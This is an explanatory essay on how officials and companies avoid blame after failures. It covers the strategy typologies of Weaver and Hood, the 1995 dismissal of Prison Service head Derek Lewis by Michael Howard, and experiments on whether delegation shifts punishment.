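# Blame avoidance: how officials and companies escape accountability after decisions go wrong

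## What blame avoidance is and why it weakens accountability

Blame avoidance is what a person or an organisation does, before or after a failure, to reduce the blame it receives. A minister who hands an awkward decision to a commission may be practising it, and so may a company that announces a product recall on the eve of a public holiday. Political scientists have studied the subject under that name since the 1980s. Much of their work concerns governments that wanted to cut pensions and benefits without losing the next election, and the rest covers agencies, crises and failed public projects. Some of the behaviour they describe is hard to tell from ordinary good management, but it still weakens accountability. To deal with a bad decision, a parliament or a court needs to establish that something went wrong and whose decision it was, and blame avoidance makes both harder to establish.

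### The two parts of blame

To blame someone, people must believe that an avoidable harm occurred and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, call these two parts perceived loss and perceived responsibility, and argue that people direct their anger at a target only when both are present. If a river floods a town after a storm that no forecaster saw coming, the residents have suffered a loss but have nobody to blame for it. If the council had cancelled repairs to the flood wall the year before, the residents could blame the council.

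An accused official can offer a justification or an excuse, two defences that the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished in the 1950s. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility.

Denying the harm can often work, even though it may sound like the weaker defence. *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* classes the chaotic launch of healthcare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website, as a controversial event. It reserves the word "failure" for what such an event may become after politicians have fought over it. Until then, people can dispute how large the harm was and even whether there was any.

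Circumstances outside the official's control also matter. Hinterleitner and Sager argue that the sense of loss is strongest when the damage is sudden and falls on a few people, and when the national press tends towards personal and aggressive coverage. Responsibility is easier to assign in a centralised country such as the United Kingdom than in Germany, Switzerland or the United States, where several levels of government were usually involved in what went wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager expect even a skilful defence to make little difference when the loss is large and the culprit is obvious.

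### What accountability requires

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good that a government might do. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

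Scholars have argued over whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens included it because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He counted fines and forced resignations as consequences, but also having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The body that asks the questions doesn't have to be the one that punishes. An ombudsman with no enforcement power, for example, can expose waste and recommend a remedy, then leave it to parliament to press the minister.

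The definition excludes some practices that are often called accountability. Publishing documents gives a forum useful material, but it obliges no one to read them or answer questions about them. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns conduct that has already taken place. Bovens did allow that the prospect of later scrutiny affects how people behave beforehand, which is usually the argument in favour of accountability. But an official who expects hard questions can respond by taking more care over the decision or by arranging for somebody else to face the questions.

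### Why avoiding blame comes before claiming credit

The standard explanation of why officials so often try to avoid blame comes from the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to what he called the negativity bias of voters, who react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains.

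Suppose a reform makes 60 out of every 100 voters better off by one unit and the other 40 worse off by the same amount. If voters weigh gains and losses equally, the politician behind the reform gains 20 units of goodwill. If losses count double, the 40 losses weigh as much as 80 gains, and the politician loses 20 units. A politician who understands this will either drop the reform or look for a way to carry it out without being seen as responsible.

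Weaver's list of the ways includes:

- agenda limitation, which keeps the painful question from coming up for decision at all;
- scapegoating, which pins the harm on somebody else;
- passing the buck, which makes somebody else take the decision;
- defection, or "jumping on the bandwagon", which means abandoning an unpopular position for the popular one.

He added that politicians who fear blame will give up discretion, even where keeping it would have let them claim credit. He explained why avoiding blame takes priority: "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed".

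Weaver returned to the subject a quarter of a century later in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), which describes how the US Congress closed military bases even though no member wanted to close one in their own district. A commission drew up the list, Congress could only accept or reject it whole, and in several rounds the list took effect automatically unless Congress voted it down. In a related method, "circling the wagons", the leaders of both parties strike a deal in private and then defend it together, so that neither can attack the other for it. In "government by autopilot", legislators write a formula that will cut a pension or raise a tax years later when some trigger is reached, hoping that by then they won't be blamed for it.

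None of these devices is reliable. By Weaver's count, commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded, and they do best where the parties already roughly agree and want shared cover against angry voters. Politicians can also override autopilots, as they did in Sweden and Germany when they softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached. Weaver's concern in 2013 was deadlock, and he presented most of these devices as ways out of it. A commission can serve that purpose by shielding politicians from voters, but the same shield makes it harder to know afterwards whom to hold responsible for a closed base.

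### Three families of strategy

Most later writers use the classification of blame-avoidance strategies developed by Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford. In its memoir of him, the British Academy lists blame avoidance among the topics on which he made early and decisive contributions. In *The Blame Game* (2010), Hood sorted the strategies into three families, according to whether the blame-avoider changes what people hear, who holds formal responsibility, or how the work proceeds.

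Presentational strategies include spinning the story, manipulating the media and keeping a low profile, according to Boerbaitz's review of the book. In agency strategies, an official delegates formal responsibility to another body, spreads it over several or puts it off. Massey, another reviewer, includes the use of markets and devolved management to deliver public services, which he says gives senior people "a veneer of deniability" when their own decisions on budgets or training contribute to a disaster. Policy strategies protect people through the way an organisation works. It can adopt strict protocols, so that staff have followed the rules whatever happens. It can also leave decisions to named individuals lower down, who then carry the risk alone but can protect themselves by organising into a strong union.

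Hood's account covers not only ministers but also chief executives and the heads of charities, the middle managers below them, and the bus drivers and social workers who deal with the public. These people do not all want the same thing, and a rule that protects a chief executive may well leave a bus driver open to blame.

An invented case shows how the families are used together. A transport ministry owns 900 road bridges. In March an inspector passes one as sound, and in October a cracked girder gives way and injures four people. A parliamentary committee wants to know why nobody noticed the crack.

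Three years earlier the minister had moved bridge inspection out of the ministry into a new agency, and the agency had hired an engineering firm to do the work. In its effect, at least, this is an agency strategy. The minister can refer the committee to the head of the agency, who can refer it to the firm. In Bovens's terms the strategy obstructs questioning, because the people who turn up to answer did not set the inspection budget. It also diverts the consequences, which land some way below the minister. (Something similar happened in Britain in 1995, when the home secretary dismissed the head of the Prison Service and kept his own post.)

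The agency had also issued a checklist of forty items. The inspector ticked all forty, but the list did not include the joint that failed. This policy strategy makes it harder for the committee to pass judgement. The committee can see that the inspection was useless, but it cannot point to a broken rule, and the firm can produce a completed form.

Presentational blame avoidance starts after the collapse. The minister tells reporters that the bridge was seventy years old, that the autumn rain was the heaviest in decades, and that no inspection would have caught the fault. The ministry releases the maintenance records late on a Friday. The committee gets an explanation, but the minister has chosen its contents to make the harm look unavoidable, and if the committee accepts it, the committee has nothing left to judge.

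### Many hands

The committee might ask who left the joint off the checklist. Suppose a working group of twelve engineers chose the forty items, starting from a consultant's draft and knowing that the finance ministry would pay for inspections of at most two hours. One engineer mentioned the joint, but the others thought it a low priority. Nobody decided that the bridge should go uninspected at the point where it broke.

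When many people contribute to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He saw problems with the two usual solutions. Blaming the person at the top, as under the doctrine of ministerial responsibility, can punish someone who neither knew nor could have known what was happening. Holding the whole group responsible tends to mean that no member faces consequences. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. That is fair, but it requires a lot of information, much of it held by the people under investigation.

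Responsibility can be split among many people without anyone trying to avoid blame. A bridge, for example, may have twelve engineers because it is complicated and together they know more than one would. But anyone who wants protection from blame can also add people to a decision until no one's share of the responsibility is worth pursuing.

### Before the failure and after it

The minister had to create the agency before the girder broke, so this was an example of what Hinterleitner and Sager call anticipatory blame avoidance. Such efforts take place before anyone is angry, and aim to keep a troublesome event off the political agenda or to prepare a defence in case it gets there. Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish them from reactive blame avoidance, which is the public fight that follows. They compare the first kind to Machiavelli's fox, who recognises traps, and the second to his lion,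 who frightens off wolves.

They model blame avoidance before and after a scandal breaks as successive games. Call *p* the probability that a mishap becomes a public event that attracts blame, and *q* the probability that the official then suffers for it. Beforehand, the official's chance of suffering is *p* × *q*. With invented values of 0.4 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, it is 0.2. An official with time to prepare can try to lower both. Policy strategies mostly lower *p*, by making decisions automatic or losses less visible, while agency strategies mostly lower *q*, by putting others in place who could be blamed. Once the scandal has broken, *p* is 1, so the official faces a 0.5 chance of suffering and can only try to lower *q*.

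Officials also have fewer tools once a crisis has begun. A minister can hardly blame a collapse on an independent inspection agency set up the week after it. Hinterleitner and Sager observe that delegation and new rules usually take too long to arrange in a crisis and lack credibility when rushed. Officials are left with mostly presentational options: arguing their case, launching an inquiry, promising a reform that may be largely symbolic, or demoting a subordinate. Hood and his colleagues also used British exam failures to test whether officials under pressure retreat in stages, ceasing to deny the problem before they cease to deny responsibility. How well any of this works depends on the official's skill in argument, public standing, support from party and prime minister, and any defences built earlier.

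To prepare for blame, an official needs early information about what might go wrong and the formal authority to reassign responsibility for it, and often has neither. No official can delegate everything, and a minister who has made the inspection agency responsible for bridge collapses cannot easily take credit for a decade of safe bridges. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to save their anticipatory efforts for the fields where blame is most likely, which suggests that delegation and automatic rules will be most extensive where the work is dangerous or politically charged.

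### The trouble with motive

The bridge story doesn't prove that the minister was avoiding blame. A specialist agency may well inspect bridges better than a ministry, checklists catch faults that tired inspectors miss, and an engineering firm may be cheaper. Every arrangement that protected the minister also has a respectable reason, which the minister will give, perhaps sincerely.

The main weakness of the literature on blame avoidance is the difficulty of proving intent. According to Boerbaitz, researchers can try to expose what officials really intended, which is reliable but very hard, or guess at their intentions from the consequences, which is easy but proves little. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who decide on early release for potentially dangerous prisoners and often rely on a commission of experts. The experts presumably know more about the risk of reoffending,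 but having consulted them also helps officials deflect blame if a released prisoner kills someone. Even proof that the commission deflects blame would not show that anyone created it for that purpose, because officials can avoid blame by using structures they inherited.

If anticipatory blame avoidance works perfectly, there is no scandal to study, so the well-known cases probably over-represent attempts that at least partly failed.

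Hinterleitner and Sager suggest two ways to investigate whether governments delegate or adopt automatic rules to avoid blame. Researchers can compare fields to see whether those that attract more blame have more delegation and more automatic rules. They can also trace an existing arrangement through the record to find out who set it up and what worried them. The comparison is flawed because fields that attract more blame also tend to be technical, so a government unconcerned about blame would still delegate to experts. Tracing provides better evidence, but it is much slower and depends on someone having written the worry down.

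Hood answered that officials can sometimes deflect future blame and improve their organisation at the same time. A director who responds to a failure by giving some of the office's powers to an advisory board, for example, may do both. Boerbaitz, reporting this argument, notes that many agency strategies still end up stalling or limiting debate. Hood also argued that the blame game itself does some good. A public quarrel over who was at fault can teach people how a part of government works, which most of them would never otherwise have learned, and can help to settle responsibilities that had been unclear. Massey, summarising this part of the book, adds that the fear of blame stops people from bending safety rules and helps to prevent corruption.

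This argument has some merit, and it means that not every delegation should be treated as an attempt to avoid blame. But the benefits are uneven. A quarrel between a minister and an agency head clarifies responsibility if some forum can make both of them answer and then decide between them. If they just blame each other until the newspapers lose interest, the public learns that the arrangement is confusing but not who was responsible. Hood recognised this, and his book also discusses cases where responsibility can't be traced and organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything.

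So motive is a poor place to start when examining a particular failure. There is better evidence of who made the decision, who was blamed for it, and who faced what consequences. In the bridge case, the minister set the budget and created the agency, and a working group wrote the checklist. If only the inspector who ticked all forty boxes loses a job, the people whose choices mattered most have escaped that consequence, whatever they intended.

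## The dismissal of the head of the Prison Service in 1995

On 16 October 1995 Michael Howard, the British home secretary, told the House of Commons that he had dismissed Derek Lewis, the director general of the Prison Service in England and Wales. Nine dangerous prisoners had escaped from two high-security prisons in under four months. Howard said that he was responsible for prison policy and Lewis for running the prisons, and that the failures lay in how they were run. Lewis replied that Howard had helped to run them throughout. Their dispute left an unusually full record, including minutes of a kind that ministers normally keep secret, which allows a comparison between the division of labour Howard described and what the two men did.

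### An agency inside a ministry

An executive agency is a part of a government department with its own chief executive, who manages it from day to day and works towards targets set by a minister. Margaret Thatcher's government announced the first agencies in 1988 under the Next Steps programme, and within a decade there were more than a hundred. Thatcher promised MPs that ministers would continue to account to Parliament for everything the agencies did. Each agency has a framework document, a public statement of its goals and the powers the minister has delegated to the chief executive. Polidano (1999), in *The Bureaucrat Who Fell Under a Bus*, observes that these documents usually leave plenty of room for argument about which powers have been delegated.

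The Prison Service became an agency in April 1993. The case for the change was respectable, since a series of inquiries had asked politicians to interfere less in managing prisons. Howard's predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, insisted on a chief executive from outside the civil service and chose Lewis, who had revived ailing media companies but had no experience of prisons.

Section 1 of the Prison Act 1952 still gave the home secretary all powers over prisons and prisoners. Jack Straw, Labour's shadow home secretary, pointed out that it made no distinction between policy and operations. Both sides read key passages of the framework document aloud in Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The document made the director general responsible for day-to-day management, in which the home secretary would "not normally become involved". But the home secretary could expect the director general to consult him on any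 operational matter that might cause "grave public or parliamentary concern", which covers a great deal in a prison system. He could therefore involve himself as closely as he liked and still claim to be following the document, because it said only that he would not "normally" do so.

### Two escapes and two reports

On 9 September 1994 six prisoners, five of them members of the IRA, broke out of a special secure unit at Whitemoor prison in Cambridgeshire and shot a guard as they escaped. They had smuggled in Semtex explosive. Howard asked Sir John Woodcock to investigate the escape and General Sir John Learmont, a former quartermaster general of the army, to review security in every prison. Howard presented Woodcock's findings to Parliament on 19 December.

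Fifteen days later three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight. According to Ward (1995), in *'Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape*, a dog handler noticed a hole in the perimeter fence, and staff then took half an hour to work out who had gone, by which time the three had been free for two and a half hours. The police caught them on 8 January. Two days later Howard announced that Parkhurst's governor, John Marriott, was leaving his post. When the Labour MP Gerald Kaufman told Howard to sack Lewis as well, Howard answered that Lewis was the best person to take the service through a difficult time.

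Learmont, whose review Howard had extended to cover Parkhurst, reported in October. He described "a chapter of errors at every level". *Howard fires prison chief over debacle* (Mills, 1995) reported that he also called the service's senior management "lax and unprofessional". Howard suggested that Lewis give up the job at the end of the year. Lewis refused in a letter published as *'Your objectives were achieved'* (Lewis, 1995). He wrote that the service had met every objective Howard had set for the previous year and all but one of Clarke's for the year before, and that the whole prisons board had confidence in him. Howard dismissed him the same day.

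Some board members had tried to prevent the dismissal. Macintyre and Mills (1995), in *Howard was warned not to sack Lewis*, revealed that Sir Duncan Nichol, a former chief executive of the National Health Service, had written to the Home Office twice in the week before it, saying it would be "severely damaging". Two other non-executive members resigned in protest.

### Howard's defence

Howard put his position to the Commons in three sentences. He was accountable to the House for all matters concerning the Prison Service. He was "accountable and responsible for all policy decisions". Lewis was responsible for day-to-day operations. By "accountable" he meant that he would come to the House, answer questions and put things right. By "responsible" he meant that he would take the blame. In Bovens's terms he accepted the duty to explain everything, but accepted the consequences only where his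 own policy was at fault. (Kaufman looked up both words in the Oxford English Dictionary and found each used to define the other.)

Howard pointed out that this formula had been used before. He quoted Lord Prior, who was Northern Ireland secretary when 38 IRA prisoners escaped from the Maze prison in 1983. Prior had promised to resign if the inquiry traced the escape to his policy or to something he had neglected to do.

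Howard's argument has some force. Nobody expects a home secretary to check whether prison officers are searching visitors, and Learmont found that staff at Parkhurst had disregarded the service's own security manual. Judge Stephen Tumim, the chief inspector of prisons, had inspected Parkhurst some months before the escape and was worried enough to write to Lewis at once, copying in Howard. Howard told MPs that he immediately asked Lewis for a full report, and that Lewis assured him the prison had carried out all of Tumim's recommendations. If that is right, Howard did much of what a minister could reasonably do. Under Dennis Thompson's test, which is based on what people contributed and what they could have known, Lewis would then bear more of the blame.

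Howard's claim that Learmont had cleared him was weaker, because it relied on the absence of criticism. He told the House that Learmont had not found that any of Howard's policy decisions had caused the escape, directly or indirectly. Straw could find nothing in the report to support this. Howard referred him to Learmont's covering letter, quoted in Hansard for 16 October 1995, which said that Learmont had sent warnings to people he might criticise, up to the level of the prisons board. Learmont wrote that this showed how far responsibility reached and "where the criticism stops". Howard did not sit on the board. But Learmont's subject was prison security, and a Labour MP, Mike O'Brien, argued that he had never set out to apportion political blame, because that was the job of the House.

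Straw also accused Howard of interfering daily in the running of the service. Howard replied, "I reject absolutely the hon. Gentleman's allegations of interference." He said he could not be properly accountable to the House unless he knew what was happening in the prisons, and that ministers who failed to ask would be neglecting their duty. With this clever answer, he presented his involvement in operations as evidence of how seriously he took accountability.

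### Where policy stopped

The defence depended on other people being able to tell policy from operations. Woodcock had tried to do so after Whitemoor and failed. He reported confusion at all levels of the service about the roles of ministers, headquarters and governors, and "the difficulty of determining what is an operational matter and what is policy". According to Straw, Howard responded that the report contained no recommendations to him.

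Ten months later Learmont wrote that the director general needed "minimum political involvement" in daily operations, but described a service in which ministers were heavily involved. Over 83 working days the Prison Service sent ministers 1,000 documents, about twelve a day, including 137 full submissions. Lewis also cited the 137 submissions, which he said the Home Office had required from him between October 1994 and January 1995. The figure may exaggerate the usual number, because those months included the aftermath of Whitemoor and the escape from Parkhurst, when any home secretary would have wanted more paperwork.

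Straw asked how many of the submissions concerned policy and how many concerned operations, but he did not get an answer. When another Labour MP asked for a list, Ann Widdecombe, the prisons minister, refused, saying that advice to ministers is confidential (Hansard, 26 October 1995). MPs therefore knew how much ministers had asked for, but could not tell how much of it concerned policy and how much concerned operations, the distinction on which Howard's defence rested.

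Ministers' replies weakened other evidence of interference. Straw understood that ministers had called Lewis out of his interview with Learmont's inquiry no fewer than five times. Widdecombe said the interview had started late, broken early for lunch and been interrupted once in the afternoon, all because a minister wanted an urgent briefing on media stories. Lewis claimed that he had attended an average of one meeting a day with Howard and others, while Howard's records showed about one a week with Howard himself. Both figures could be correct if Lewis was also counting meetings that Howard did not attend.

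Howard's own examples did his case more harm. An MP had written to him to complain that the service was putting women prisoners in handcuffs or chains, and an official had replied. Howard explained that the service had decided to handcuff women under escort "as an operational matter", without referring the decision to him. Later in the same speech he defended his part in delaying the appointment of a personnel director. Lewis had proposed a salary of £100,000 with a 20 per cent bonus, which Howard thought excessive. Howard said that this decision lay outside Lewis's authority, and he may have been right, but it is hard to think of a definition of policy that includes one manager's pay but not the handcuffing of women.

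Howard's policies also affected how the prisons worked. He was proud of having introduced compulsory drug tests and cut home leave by half, and made no apology for intervening. Alan Beith, a Liberal Democrat, replied that so many initiatives had drawn managers away from security. He cited an inquiry into trouble at another prison, Everthorpe, which had found that preparing to compete with private firms took up a substantial part of the managers' time in the months before the trouble. A minister can therefore shape operations without issuing operational orders, but Howard's critics never established that any order or initiative of his allowed the prisoners to escape from Parkhurst.

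Tumim said that if a minister could divide policy from operations in this way, "the Home Secretary is not responsible for anything at all". When a policy fails, it fails at a particular prison, so the minister can always call the failure operational. Tumim's objection did not depend on proving interference.

### The governor of Parkhurst

The best-documented dispute concerned the removal of Marriott in January. Under the service's rules, it was Lewis who decided whether to move or discipline a governor. On 9 January he decided to move Marriott to other duties and rejected suspension as unjustified. The next morning he met Howard, who was due to make a statement to the Commons that afternoon.

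Howard took the rare step of releasing the official note of the meeting. According to the note, he agreed that Marriott could not stay, but "wondered whether it was right" to move him instead of suspending him. Lewis explained his reasons, and Howard said people would almost inevitably see the move as a fudge. Lewis did not change his mind, and Marriott was not suspended. At ten past four Howard told the House that the governor was "today being removed from his duties".

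Lewis went much further in his legal claim, alleging that Howard had put extreme pressure on him to suspend Marriott, set a deadline for him to reconsider, and suggested that he might overrule him. Lewis also said that he had objected to the word "today" in Howard's statement, because he had left the exact timing to his operational director, who was then on her way to the island. Howard denied giving any instruction or threatening to overrule anyone. He agreed that there was a deadline, but said it was only because he had to settle what he would tell the House. He also said that somebody else at the meeting had drafted the statement, including the word "today", and that he and Lewis had both approved it. Tony Blair, the leader of the opposition, complained that Howard had now been asked seven times whether removing Marriott that day had been his idea.

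Lewis had weakened his own case. He later called the distinction between policy and operations "a political figleaf", but on 15 January he had told a television interviewer that Marriott's removal was an operational decision taken within the service. Three days after the interview, a committee of MPs asked him whether Howard had told him to have Marriott off the premises by the afternoon, and he said no. Straw pointed out that agency heads gave evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers and subject to their instructions. Howard replied that no rule required a civil servant to lie to Parliament.

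The note supports part of each man's account, since it shows that Howard pressed for a suspension but did not get one. Who chose the timing remains in dispute. Howard refused to let the operational director and Marriott give evidence, saying that neither had been at the meeting.

Sir Peter Lloyd, a Conservative former prisons minister, told the House that it would have been perfectly proper for Howard to overrule Lewis on a matter of such public interest. Polidano agrees that Howard had no need to play down his involvement, though he thinks this became clear only with hindsight. But if Howard had admitted to directing one operational decision, MPs would have asked about the others, and his claim to be responsible only for policy would have been much harder to sustain. Straw made this point at the start of the debate, arguing that Howard had to hide the occasions when he ran the prisons to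 maintain the fiction that he did not.

At the end of the debate on 19 October, the Commons rejected Labour's motion by 280 votes to 231. It then resolved that the home secretary was responsible for policy and the director general for the day-to-day operation of the service. With the help of a government majority, the Commons had adopted Howard's defence, which it was supposed to judge.

### Office, money and reputation

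Marriott and Lewis lost their posts, but Howard remained home secretary until his party lost the 1997 general election, so by that measure the strategy worked.

Lewis sued for wrongful dismissal and demanded internal documents. He believed they would expose ministers' involvement in the smallest details of prison management, Toynbee reported in *My life with Michael Howard*. In 1996, before a trial, the Home Office's solicitors submitted to judgment in Lewis's favour at a private meeting at the High Court, according to The Irish Times' *Ex prison chief claims victory*. The Home Office paid £220,000, with costs of around £50,000, against an original claim of £300,000, according to The Independent.

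The Home Office said that it was paying "without admitting liability" for a dismissal without notice. Lewis had shown that Howard could not break the contract without paying, but not that Howard was to blame for the state of the prisons. The case ended before a judge could hear evidence on that question. The settlement cost public money and spared ministers a dispute in open court over the documents.

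Howard's own side later damaged his reputation. Widdecombe had closed the debate of 19 October for the government, and had mocked the opposition for arguing over the precise words used at a meeting ten months earlier. But in May 1997, when Howard was standing for the leadership of the Conservative party, she said that the dismissal had been unfair and accused him of having misled Parliament by refusing to admit how heavily he had intervened, particularly over Marriott. Lloyd supported her. Polidano writes that many people thought her attack had wrecked Howard's chances in that contest. Howard had kept his job after the escapes, but his account of what he had said to Lewis may have lost him the party leadership.

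### Whether agencies changed anything

Many academics concluded from the affair that agencies had given ministers a new way to escape blame. Polidano disagrees, and his best evidence predates the agencies. After the Maze escape in 1983 and another from Brixton prison in 1991, the minister in charge each time ordered an inquiry, said that governors managed prisons, and offered to resign only if the inquiry blamed his policy or his own negligence. Both governors retired. In the Brixton case, the police had warned the Home Office of a breakout, but the responsible directorate had not told the prison. The head of the directorate was transferred, and the home secretary, who said he knew nothing of the warning, kept his job. MPs objected to this division of responsibility in 1983 but did not object in 1991. In Polidano's view, Next Steps merely formalised what ministers already did.

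Barker's *Political Responsibility for UK Prison Security* (1998) also goes back to 1983. Drawing on interviews with senior figures, he reviews four serious failures of prison security and says ministers' standard position was to blame operational error instead of the policy framework. But he treats the dismissal and the lawsuit as unprecedented, and as part of a wider conflict between managers who wanted to manage and ministers whose responsibility was comprehensive in theory but largely symbolic. According to Polidano, Barker recognises the earlier pattern but still thinks Next Steps allowed ministers to shed responsibility for operations while keeping control of them.

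Polidano is right about where the excuse came from, since Prior was using it ten years before the Prison Service became an agency. He is less convincing when he argues that the distinction between policy and operations works well enough in practice. He cites a senior official's estimate that only two of 124 agencies had run into serious trouble, and figures showing that MPs sent most of their questions and letters to a handful of agencies. But agencies that nobody asks about don't show whether the distinction works when something has gone badly wrong and the minister has a reason to draw the line in a convenient place.

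Agency status changed the position of the official who took the blame. Lewis was better known than the civil servants who had been moved or retired after earlier escapes, which made him more useful to dismiss. He also had a contract and a list of published targets that he had met, which gave him grounds to sue. Polidano counts this as protection against scapegoating, though it was limited, since Lewis got his money but did not get his job back.

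A popular proposal was to let agency heads answer to parliamentary committees in their own right, instead of on behalf of ministers. Polidano doubts this would have helped, and cites a Canadian case from 1991. Just after the Gulf War, Canadian officials had let Iraq's former ambassador to the United States immigrate to Canada remarkably quickly. Ministers said nobody had told them, and blamed a civil servant and a political aide. A parliamentary committee questioned both men, split along party lines, and agreed only on the order of events. The Commons vote of 19 October gives little reason to think British MPs would have done better.

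In 1996 Howard gave Lewis's job to Richard Tilt, the first director general to have run a prison. That summer the service misread the law and released more than 500 prisoners too early. By September, according to The Independent's *Then and Now*, Tilt was resisting pressure to resign and Howard was denying responsibility.

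## Experiments on whether delegation shifts blame

Michael Howard kept his post in 1995 and Derek Lewis lost his, but one case is not enough to tell how much delegation contributed to that difference. Howard also had a majority in the Commons, and nobody can know what would have happened after the escapes if the ministry had still managed the prisons directly. Experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale by holding the harm constant, changing who took the decision, and measuring how much blame reaches the person at the top.

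### A game with a deputy

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegation shifts blame by having students in Zurich play a game for money. Each group of four had a decider, a deputy and two receivers, who shared 20 points worth three Swiss francs each. The points could be split fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and the deputy and 1 for each receiver. The decider could choose the split or hand the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, could then pay 1 point to destroy up to 7 of the other players' points, divided among them in any way.

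The game removes most of the ordinary reasons for delegating. The deputy knows nothing that the decider doesn't, and has the same money at stake. A decider who wants the unfair split can choose it directly, and delegating only adds the risk that the deputy will choose the fair one. The decider therefore gains almost nothing from delegating except protection from the receivers.

When the decider chose the unfair split, the players held 9, 9, 1 and 1 points, so a receiver who wanted to punish had to give up their only point. Most were willing to, and on average receivers took 4.27 points from the decider, who ended up slightly worse off than a fair decider. When the decider delegated and the deputy chose the same split, receivers lost just as much but took only 1.31 points from the decider, and 3.96 from the deputy.

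| What happened | Decider's loss | Decider keeps | Deputy's loss | Deputy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the fair split | 0.19 | 4.81 | 0.15 | 4.85 |
| Decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 4.73 | 0.75 | 8.25 |
| Decider delegated, deputy was fair | 0.24 | 4.76 | 0.20 | 4.80 |
| Decider delegated, deputy was unfair | 1.31 | 7.69 | 3.96 | 5.04 |

Delegating was still risky, because only 40 per cent of the deputies who got the choice chose the unfair split. The decider's expected payoff from delegating was 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76, or about 5.93 points, which was over a point more than they could expect from choosing either split directly.

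Many deciders seem to have anticipated this. When the receivers could punish, 56 per cent of deciders delegated, compared with only 17 per cent when they could not. In a version that lasted ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second. The receivers kept sparing deciders who delegated and showed no sign of recognising the tactic.

Some businesses sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that hires out temporary executives to take unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leader can start "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor".

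### How much responsibility a delegator keeps

A decider who delegates has passed up the chance to guarantee a fair split. The receivers gave this some weight, since they took more from a delegating decider (1.31 points) than from a deputy who had no say (0.75). To explain why they did not take more, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a person's responsibility as the amount by which their action raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total increase caused by everyone involved.

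Before anyone moved in the game, the chance of an unfair split was 39 per cent, because 17 per cent of deciders chose it themselves and another 22 per cent delegated to a deputy who chose it. Once a decider had delegated, the chance was 40 per cent, the rate at which deputies were unfair. The deputy's unfair choice then raised it to 100 per cent. The decider caused 1 point of the 61-point rise and the deputy caused 60, so by this measure the decider bears about 2 per cent of the responsibility.

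Across several versions of the game, this measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure based on intentions and 21 per cent for one based only on the outcome. Receivers still punished delegators more harshly than the measure implies. When an unfair split followed delegation, the decider bore about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment.

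By this measure, someone who delegates a choice to a deputy certain to do harm bears all the responsibility, because the act of delegating determines the outcome. A minister who gives an agency too little money to do its job safely is in roughly that position. In practice people may be more lenient. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could either divide $10 with a recipient or take money from an intermediary, who then had that much less to share. An observer saw every move and could punish only the player. The observer punished the player less for taking all the intermediary's money than for keeping the money directly, although the recipient got nothing either way.

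Delegating to a die protected deciders less than delegating to a deputy. In one version of the game, deciders could delegate only to a die with a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked that split, receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 when the decider had chosen it directly. Much of the protection in the main game therefore seems to come from having somebody else to punish. Luck also affected the punishment, as receivers took only 0.56 points from the decider when the die picked the fair split, even though the decider had done the same thing.

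### Potholes in Normaltown

Voters rarely see a politician's choices as clearly as the receivers saw the decider's. James, Jilke and colleagues, in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, tested a situation closer to ordinary politics. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown, and showed them three photographs of badly damaged roads. The participants rated the roads at about 9 out of 100. Each of four groups then read a different extract from the council's website. One extract did not mention who managed road maintenance. The others said it was managed by the local politicians, a unit inside the council or a private company. Everyone then rated how far the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

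With no information about management, average blame was 75.4. Saying that the politicians managed the work raised it by 5.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 8.8). Compared with that higher score, blame was 4.2 points lower when the internal unit was named (interval 0.5 to 7.8) and 2.7 points lower when the private company was named, though the second difference could be due to chance.

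Delegating to the internal unit spared politicians the extra blame that came with managing the roads themselves, but it did not reduce blame below the level found among people who knew nothing about the arrangements. A council whose residents don't know who runs the roads would have done at least as well by saying nothing. The effects were also small. The four descriptions together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in blame, and even the politicians who were blamed least scored above 75.

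James and colleagues suggest that people blamed the politicians for choosing a private firm. They cite polling in which 40 per cent of respondents were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27 per cent for charities. This is plausible, but the experiment is only weak evidence that a contractor protects politicians less than an internal unit does. Scores in the contractor and internal-unit groups differed by about 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about one when the council names a contractor instead of the politicians.

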